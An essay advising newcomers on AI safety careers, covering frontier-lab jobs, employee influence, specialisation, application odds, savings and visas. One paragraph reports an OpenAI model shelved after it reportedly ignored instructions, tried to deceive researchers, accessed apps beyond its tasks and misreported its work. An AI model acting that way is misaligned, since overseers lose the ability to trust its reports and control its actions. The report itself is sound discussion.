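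Some people inside the companies accept part of the criticism. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026). He said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who has often argued against hype about AI, finds this indefensible. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, he argues that people who believe they are building a weapon that dangerous should stop.

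People who argue for and against joining an AI company may both exaggerate the stakes of a beginner's decision. Anthropic rejects nearly all applicants to its fellowship, so if one person turns down a place, somebody nearly as good will probably take it. Her effect on the company, good or bad, is the difference between what she would do there and what that person would do. What the job teaches her, and how it changes her judgement, may matter more.

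*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes such a change. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing the letter. Staff who believe that Anthropic will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. They also have a reason to distrust competitors, because racing against OpenAI becomes harder to defend the better its intentions look. Zarkesh did not fully recognise this reasoning until after leaving.

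The letter credits Anthropic with useful research and costly safety measures but concludes that the company has probably sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the output of Anthropic's. It doesn't estimate how much faster AI has advanced as a result. People who resign also have a reason to believe they were right to go, so motivated reasoning can affect both those who leave and those who stay. Before her first day, a newcomer could write down which decisions would make her leave and give the list to a friend outside the company.

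### Can employees change what a company does?

Many people take these jobs hoping to influence the company from inside. Events in 2026 give some idea of how realistic that is.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February in a new version of its safety policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Having many employees who cared about safety was evidently not enough to keep the pledge in place, though it is unclear how many of them opposed the change. Some may have thought that a pause by one company would only help its rivals. The change also did not rule out slowing down, and according to Zarkesh, Anthropic later delayed its next frontier training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

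In July, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to regulate AI and slow it down. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* gives the number but not how many signatories worked on safety. The letter shows that the concern is widespread in the industry. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed "pacing" too. The letter may have helped to spread the idea, but by then METR had published its findings on the break-in at Hugging Face and a researcher had resigned very publicly, so it is impossible to isolate the letter's effect. The government had still not acted on the letter.

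That researcher was Jacob Coxon, who was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working not on safety but on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general ability. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and that his post had drawn more than 115 million views. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention that grew when the chief executives called for a slowdown.

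A junior employee can therefore affect the public debate by leaving, but someone who plans to resign if things go wrong can't count on being heard. Coxon left just after METR's report, when the public was ready to listen. Mrinank Sharma held a more senior safety post when he resigned from Anthropic in February, the month it dropped its pledge. His letter, which Global News covered, was less specific and ranged from bioterrorism to sycophancy. We can also learn little from Coxon's case about what he could have achieved by staying, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors.

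OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that internal testing can stop a release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its tasks. Saachi Jain, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, said publicly that it had got worse in two respects. But customers don't want a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve it. The company was also under intense scrutiny at the time, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). We can't tell from this episode whether safety staff would have prevailed if the model had been dangerous but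 had sold well.

People who object inside a company can also lose their jobs. That autumn OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had pushed for more cooperation with outsiders and warned against new model designs that would make their reasoning harder to read. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't settle who is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties, which would matter even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

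Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure often works because the companies fear losing staff, and he wants more people to apply it. One of his examples is a draft law that Anthropic circulated privately. Under it, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court in Washington that catastrophe was imminent, and the order would lapse after 45 days. After fierce criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the parts that restricted state laws. By Wiblin's account, though, it had not agreed to let states halt training themselves, which he considered the most important point.

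In most of these cases, people had influence when they acted in large numbers, attracted publicity or found a fault that also harmed the product. A new employee has little of this influence alone. Before accepting an offer, she can ask whether her team's results have ever delayed a release, who can overrule them, and what she may publish or discuss with outside evaluators. The answers may soon change. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, and its head of safety left in July 2026 as the company merged safety with research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

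A job at a frontier laboratory also affects a researcher's later career. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says that former employees find it easy to raise money for start-ups, and that one testified to a Senate committee. It warns that an AI disaster could damage the laboratories' reputations and hurt their former employees, especially in government. Many former employees have moved into government or strategy work despite this risk.

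### A speciality or skills that travel

Deep knowledge of one subject makes a beginner useful to a particular team sooner. Someone who has spent a year studying how to detect deception in models can offer more to a mentor in that area than someone who has sampled five subjects. One newcomer had spent so long comparing risks and remedies that they said failing to specialise was "slowly killing me". The suggested solution was to list the five best options and choose one by rolling dice.

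Specialising is riskier in a field that depends heavily on a few donors and where research priorities shift. Interpretability, for example, could lose its funding, or AI could learn to do most of the research. An interpretability researcher who programs well and designs careful experiments could then move to other machine-learning work. Someone who has mainly learned to run AI safety courses would have fewer obvious alternatives.

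80,000 Hours encourages people to bring skills from other fields. One of its staff used to write and edit texts on religion and medieval history and now writes about AI. Her manager moved from technical support into a first AI-related job, where one colleague had been a critical care nurse. These examples show that the move is possible, but they come from an organisation that offers free advice to people considering it. It also tells people under 30 not to stay in a subject just because they have invested in it. It warns young academics that switching probably weakens their chances of an academic job, so a biologist who leaves may find it hard to return.

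General skills can also lose value. Programming is a less secure fallback than it once seemed, because employers have begun to hire fewer young software developers. Choosing a question, judging evidence, managing a project and explaining a result are skills that may stay useful for longer. A beginner can learn them while specialising if she picks a project that requires them.

### More applications or a better record?

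An applicant with a 5 per cent chance at each of ten full-time fellowships has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one offer, if the results are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The 5 per cent figure is close to MATS's recent acceptance rate.

In practice the results are not independent, because each applicant sends much the same record to every programme. Suppose one applicant in five has a strong record and a 17 per cent chance of an offer from each programme, while the other four have a 2 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent. After ten applications, a strong applicant has an 84 per cent chance of at least one offer and a weak applicant has an 18 per cent chance. Across the whole group, the chance is 32 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if the results were independent.

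An applicant can also learn from rejections. Someone who doesn't know whether she is in the stronger or weaker group would start with a 5 per cent chance of an offer per application. After ten rejections she is probably in the weaker group, and her chance on the eleventh application falls to about 2.7 per cent. A weak applicant who goes from ten applications to twenty raises her overall chance of an offer from 18 to 33 per cent. If she first improved her record enough to have a 5 per cent chance each time, ten applications would give her a 40 per cent chance. With so many people competing for each junior post, working on a good project can be a better use of time than applying more often.

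*Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends volunteering to people who expect powerful AI soon, can motivate themselves, have savings and keep getting rejected. It advises them to choose a risk, find out who is working on it and offer those people specific help for free. Its author spent most of seven months applying before changing course. Bryce Robertson volunteered for Alignment Ecosystem Development and did such good work that he was later put in charge of it. The post does not report how many volunteers got nothing. It also asks readers to donate to the EA Hotel, which supported the author and gives people working on such projects cheap or free food and lodging.

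The main drawback of working alone is slow feedback. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, which is hard to arrange without a formal position. Interpretability is better suited to independent work than many subjects because experiments produce results quickly. Policy is a poor choice for someone working alone, since a lobbyist without contacts or experience can do harm.

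A newcomer can avoid much of the risk by working outside the field in a job that leaves some free hours. Part-time fellowships like SPAR fit around full-time work, and one commenter thinks most people can find four to eight hours a week. Another, who still wants to apply for suitable safety jobs, suggests spending a fifth of the time on applications and the rest on projects. This route is slow, but the newcomer can find out whether she likes the work before giving up her income.

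### Savings, visas and strain

A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* advises people to save enough to cover the time they plan to go without pay, plus at least six months and preferably a year. For someone who spends $2,500 a month and plans to work unpaid for a year, that means $45,000 to $60,000. Anyone who runs out of money may find that AI has made it harder to get hired again. The commenter also advises against independent work as a first job, since six months with a boss teaches basic professional habits. Coefficient Giving and BlueDot offer grants for career changes, so it makes sense to apply before resigning.

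Some people should probably not enter full-time yet. One commenter advises anyone who has dependants, or who has no family or state support to fall back on, to concentrate on earning money. These people could save enough to pay for their own work later, or give perhaps a tenth of their income to support someone else's. Another commenter has seen people pressed to prove their commitment by leaving their jobs or studies, even when this would have put their families in financial trouble. A student whose family can't support her may leave university with debts and no degree. One contributor has worked full-time on AI safety for five years without a salary and has used up most of their savings.

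Foreigners' work visas often depend on one employer, which makes it much harder for them than for citizens to resign in protest or become independent. A doctorate usually comes with a student visa and several years of funding, which may outweigh some of its disadvantages for people who want to move to the United States or Britain. Visa rules vary and change, so applicants should ask whether an organisation can sponsor them before spending days on its tests. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* complains that employers are often vague about sponsorship.

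Moving to London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where the field is concentrated, makes it easier to meet people who work in it, but rents are high. Online programmes let people try the work before they move.

The strain differs by route. Doctoral students are known for poor mental health, and Gleave suspects that independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits are no better off. He thinks people often do better in structured jobs with good managers. Work at frontier laboratories can be exhausting in a crisis. etnet's *OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reports that after the incidents of 2026, an OpenAI employee who works on agent safety called the previous months "hell" for the safety teams and said he had missed his sister's wedding. Coxon told an interviewer that colleagues at Anthropic spoke of the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity", according to International Business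 Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. People who believe that may find it hard to take a holiday, but if the forecast is wrong, they will need to be able to keep doing the job for decades.
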